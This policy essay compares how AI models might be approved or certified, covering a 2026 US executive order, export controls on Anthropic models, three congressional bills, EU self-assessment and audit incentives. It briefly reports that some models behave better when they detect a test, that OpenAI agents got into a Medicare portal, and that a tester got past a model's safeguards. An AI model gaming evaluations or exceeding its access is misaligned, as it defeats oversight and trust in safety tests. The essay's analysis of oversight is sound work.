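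Safety tests for AI are also much less reliable than tests for sugar, and even a fairly good one would make many mistakes if dangerous models are rare. Suppose developers submit 50 models a year, of which two are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones would stop an average of 1.6 dangerous models and 4.8 safe ones a year. Three-quarters of the models it failed would be safe, and a dangerous model would still pass about every two and a half years.

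Refusing to certify a model until it has had two more months of testing could be worthwhile if the danger is an epidemic, but it would make little sense if the danger is bad recipes. Certification could also fail because some models can tell a test from ordinary use and may behave better during the test, a problem the FDA doesn't have with drugs.

### How voluntary is the American review?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to Mondaq, the order was a response to models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which could find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities on their own.

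The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes a government review of AI models. National security agencies build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers who take part then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure. The test covers only cyber abilities, so a model could pass it and still give dangerous medical advice.

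The order lets developers refuse review. The official text in the Federal Register (2026) describes a policy of "working collaboratively with the private sector". Section 3(c), quoted in Arnold & Porter's *New executive order marks a shift toward hands on AI oversight* (2026), bars reading the provision as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight while stopping short of licensing. On paper, then, the review is disclosure to an expert who can't block the release.

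But the government has other powers, and it used one ten days later. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even the company's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), and the company disabled access. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the government also paused the launch of an OpenAI model.

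The adviser in that headline, Sriram Krishnan, promised in July that "there will not be an FDA for AI", meaning an agency that would make companies hire "a team of lawyers" before releasing a model. The order creates no such agency, but a developer who declines the voluntary review now knows that officials can make a model unavailable within hours by another route. This may be worse for companies than formal approval, which at least has an application form, a standard to meet and a decision date.

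The White House finalised its framework for the review in August but had not published it by September 10, CBS News (2026) reported. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the plan as saying it would exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Also in September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with the White House. They later accepted the deadlines listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each must hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company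 could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor before the auditor has examined anything.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress is considering three bills that would give federal oversight of AI a legal basis. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The bills differ on who tests the models and on what happens if nobody objects.

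| | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model needs before release | Approval | No approval, and no binding federal safety standard | To meet safety standards that the government sets |
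| Who can block a release | The government, by refusing approval | The government, if the model is dangerous | The Commerce Secretary |
| Stage in early December 2026 | Schiff announced it on December 3 | Sponsors introduced it in July and have since revised it | Discussion draft |

Only MONITOR is plainly approval. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

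The difference between a licence and a power to block matters most when the regulator has more models than it can examine. Suppose developers finish 12 models in a year and the regulator has time to examine eight. The other four would wait under a licence, but under a power to block they would go on sale unexamined unless the law made developers wait for the result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about one proposal for tests before release, which would bind only as far as the federal testing centre had the staff and tools to keep up. If Congress passed a strict law but underfunded the regulator, a licence would cause long delays and a power to block would provide little safety.

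SAFE AI goes furthest on when models are tested. Its evaluators would test them before a company uses them internally as well as before release. That might have covered the OpenAI agents that got into the Medicare portal, if the final text counts a training run as use. The bill would also let officials limit how fast a developer increases its models' abilities. Hashim and colleagues call the bill's timing its biggest problem, because the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months.

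*The FRONTIER Act* targets catastrophic risk, which its July text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines with the same thresholds as California's SB 53. It too would therefore leave out a chatbot that gives many people slightly wrong doses.

None of the three bills would override stricter state laws. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs called the SAFE AI proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have displaced many state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many of them. FRONTIER took over the oversight part of that draft, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

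### Europe's self-assessment

The European Union's AI Act already requires some AI systems to pass a "conformity assessment" before sale. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, deciding who gets a loan and scoring exams. A company that sells a system for one of these uses must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate enough. The company then signs a declaration and puts the CE mark on the product, the same mark used on European toys and kettles.

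For most of the listed uses, though, the company assesses itself. An outside body must take part only for some biometric systems, such as face recognition, and for AI inside products that already need outside assessment, which include many medical devices. A job applicant who learns that the software carries a CE mark might well assume that an independent inspector checked it, when the seller did the assessment. Companies have a legal duty to self-certify and can be fined for getting it wrong, but self-certification lacks the independent judgment that makes approval attractive.

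General-purpose models don't need such an assessment before release. The EU's AI Office can demand information from their developers and test the models, and the Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. These powers took effect in August 2026. The rules for high-risk uses were due to start in the same month, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Legislators had required high-risk systems to be accurate years before anyone had agreed on how to measure accuracy for each use.

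### What would a delay cost?

The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, which is too slow for models that developers replace within months. The 30 days in the American order are much more tolerable. If a developer finishes a new model every 90 days and each spends 30 days in review, users are one model behind for a third of the time. That is a much smaller loss than the loss of new medicines in Peltzman's study of drug approval.

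The wait can also help, because trusted partners can use early access to find and fix weaknesses that the model could exploit. A hospital that patches its software in those weeks is safer, even if the model is easy to misuse. This benefit depends on who counts as a trusted partner, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the order gives no criteria for choosing them. A small hospital that isn't chosen might never hear about a weakness in its software.

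A short deadline may lead officials to approve what they haven't finished checking. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, an AI regulator with a 30-day limit and few staff should worry more about approving bad models just before the deadline than about delaying good ones.

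### Secrecy and political pressure

An approval body has good reason to keep some of its tests secret, because developers could train their models on published questions and attackers could learn what to ask. But outsiders can't easily correct a secret test. Under the American order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the standard and makes the final decision on which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise in a position to catch the agency's errors. It proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money and whose staff already have the security clearance to check classified tests.

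The dispute over Anthropic's models shows that, without an agreed standard, a developer and the government can disagree about how serious a safety flaw is. Lawfare sets out both sides. The administration says someone got past Fable's safeguards in a way that amounted to a working cyberweapon, and that Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic says the tester exposed a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. Outsiders had little information for judging these accounts. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the government hadn't published the order when it took effect.

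An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to (S&P Global (2026)). The department withdrew the controls after a security review in which Anthropic took part, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. These events could mean that the company fixed a real danger or that officials quietly reversed an overreaction. An approval system that outsiders could trust would let them tell which.

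The independence of the federal testers is also in doubt. According to *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre, which is supposed to be independent, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A president might want a favoured company's model on sale quickly or a critic's model held back, and testers who answer to the president's staff are badly placed to resist. The request doesn't prove that anyone altered a test result.

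Drug approval has had political interference too. In 2011 the US health secretary overruled the FDA, which had been ready to let girls under 17 buy the morning-after pill Plan B One-Step without a prescription. In 2013 a federal judge threw out the restrictions and called the secretary's decision politically motivated. The judge could do this because FDA scientists had put their reasons on record. A company that loses out because of a classified AI test would find it much harder to sue, and members of the public who think officials were too lenient might have no case.

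### Who writes the rules?

In Friedman's example, barbers ended up writing the rules for their own trade, and AI companies also want some say in the rules for AI. In October 2026 Politico published a draft law that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. A company spokesperson said it would require developers to test their most powerful models, publish the findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, according to New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

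Regulatory capture is harder to avoid for AI than for barbers, because lawmakers need the companies' help. Few people outside the developers have worked on frontier models, so lawmakers who refuse all advice from industry may write rules that make no sense. The risk of capture is greater when lawmakers consult only the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked for binding standards set by government, not the companies, and for mandatory, independent audits (ARI, 2026).

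A regulator can also become dependent on the companies that fund it. Fees from drug companies cover most of the cost of the FDA's drug reviews. The fees pay for more reviewers and faster decisions, but Congress must renew them every five years, after the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry. An AI regulator that depended on five or six developers for its budget would be in a weaker position than the FDA, which deals with hundreds of companies.

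### Auditors that the factory pays

The companies in the September accord will hire their own auditors. The best evidence on this arrangement comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in India, where polluting factories must pay for regular environmental audits. Each factory used to choose its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, run with the state's pollution regulator.

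The experiment randomly assigned 233 of 473 factories to new audit rules, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. Under the new rules, the regulator assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

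Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit on particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors had been writing down figures just under the limit, regardless of actual emissions. The new rules made them 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory. Factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

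A made-up example shows why the old auditors lied. Suppose an auditor who fails a client loses $5 million in future fees, while one who falsely passes the client has a 10% chance of being caught and losing $20 million in fines and business. The expected cost of lying is $2 million, so lying is more profitable than honesty. If repeat checks raise the chance of being caught to 30%, the expected cost rises to $6 million and honesty becomes more profitable. If someone other than the client chooses the auditor, failing the client no longer costs the auditor future fees, so honesty is more profitable even at 10%.

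The experiment changed several things together, so it can't fully separate the effects of random assignment, central payment, repeat checks and bonuses. AI is also harder to audit than chimney smoke. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. A second team could rerun a test on the same version of a model, but it would struggle to repeat a judgment that a company's safety culture is good. An auditor may have to make that kind of judgment when the only standards are the company's own.

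European medical devices offer a more direct warning about product certification. A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. A German certifier paid by the company had inspected its quality system and cleared it for the CE mark. The certifier checked procedures and documents, and it told the company about inspections in advance. Hundreds of thousands of women received the implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010.

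Who chooses and pays the independent organisations under MONITOR and FRONTIER will therefore matter a great deal. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that the government must do the first assessments itself, because no independent market in AI assurance exists yet, and should later hand them over only to private testers it has approved. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry, because there are only about five frontier developers. Gujarat's method offers a compromise in which private testers do the work, but the regulator chooses them at random, pays them from a common fund and repeats some of their tests.

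### Open and foreign models

An approval system depends on the power to withhold or withdraw a product. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it or switch it off. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can copy them. An approval body can refuse permission before publication, but afterward it cannot recall the copies, and nobody can monitor how people use them. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A sensible test would therefore cover the model without them, and a developer could expect a stricter standard for open release.

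The White House plan reportedly does the reverse and exempts open models. There is a case for this, since Dahlkamp and colleagues report that open models aren't yet as capable as the best American ones, and a heavy process could burden small developers. But a threshold based on ability would exempt weaker models while still covering strong ones. A blanket exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their weights to avoid review, and unlike other kinds of release, nobody can undo that.

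Foreign developers are even harder to reach. The EU applies its law to any company that offers a model in Europe, wherever it is based, and can fine one that has customers or staff there. A developer that only posts its weights on a website abroad has little to lose. Governments could keep an unapproved model away from most ordinary users by putting legal duties on cloud companies, app stores and their own purchasing departments, but a determined criminal would still download it.

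National approval may therefore mostly delay the worst dangers rather than prevent them. If foreign open models are nine months behind the best American ones, a dangerous ability that American officials keep off the market will appear in a model they don't control about nine months later. That is long enough to patch a lot of hospital software, but much too short to build defences against every new disease. The delay helps more if governments use it to prepare, so an approval body that tells defenders what it has found is more useful than one that only rejects models.

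### A voluntary safety mark

A voluntary mark backed by outside testing is a middle option between a company's own claims and compulsory approval. Governments have tried this for connected devices such as cameras and baby monitors. Like AI, these devices can harm people other than their users, because criminals hijack thousands of them and use them together to knock websites offline.

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme began in 2020 and has four levels. For the lower two, the maker declares that the device meets requirements such as having no universal default password, and that the company will supply security updates. The upper two also require tests by an approved laboratory, and at the highest level the testers try to break into the device. Makers had obtained labels for more than 200 products within about two years. Some of these labels were compulsory, since Singapore requires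 the lowest level for home Wi-Fi routers. The number of labels also doesn't show whether buyers preferred the safer devices or whether criminals broke into fewer of them.

The American version has gone much less well, and it shows that private testers can be as exposed to politics as public ones. The Federal Communications Commission approved the rules for its Cyber Trust Mark in 2024. Accredited laboratories would test products, and buyers could scan a code for details. The commission chose UL Solutions to run the programme. UL grew out of the Underwriters' Laboratories, which Klein and Tabarrok hold up as proof that private certification works. The commission then began investigating the company's ties to China, and UL withdrew in December 2025, before any product carried the mark.

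Large buyers could still push makers to earn such a mark by requiring it. Under an executive order from June 2025, the US government plans to require the mark on the consumer devices it buys, starting in January 2027. A maker that wants those sales will have to get its devices tested, and other customers will get the safer product without looking for a label. Government departments and hospitals could do the same for AI by buying only systems that an outside party has tested for the intended job.

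AI companies can already get a voluntary certificate under an international standard called ISO/IEC 42001. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one. An accredited auditor, whom the company pays, checks how the company manages AI, including who is responsible for risks and how it reviews them. The certificate doesn't show that any particular model is safe. A useful certificate for chatbots would need to make a narrower claim that someone can test, such as an error rate below a stated limit on questions about combining medicines. It would also have to expire when the developer changed the model.
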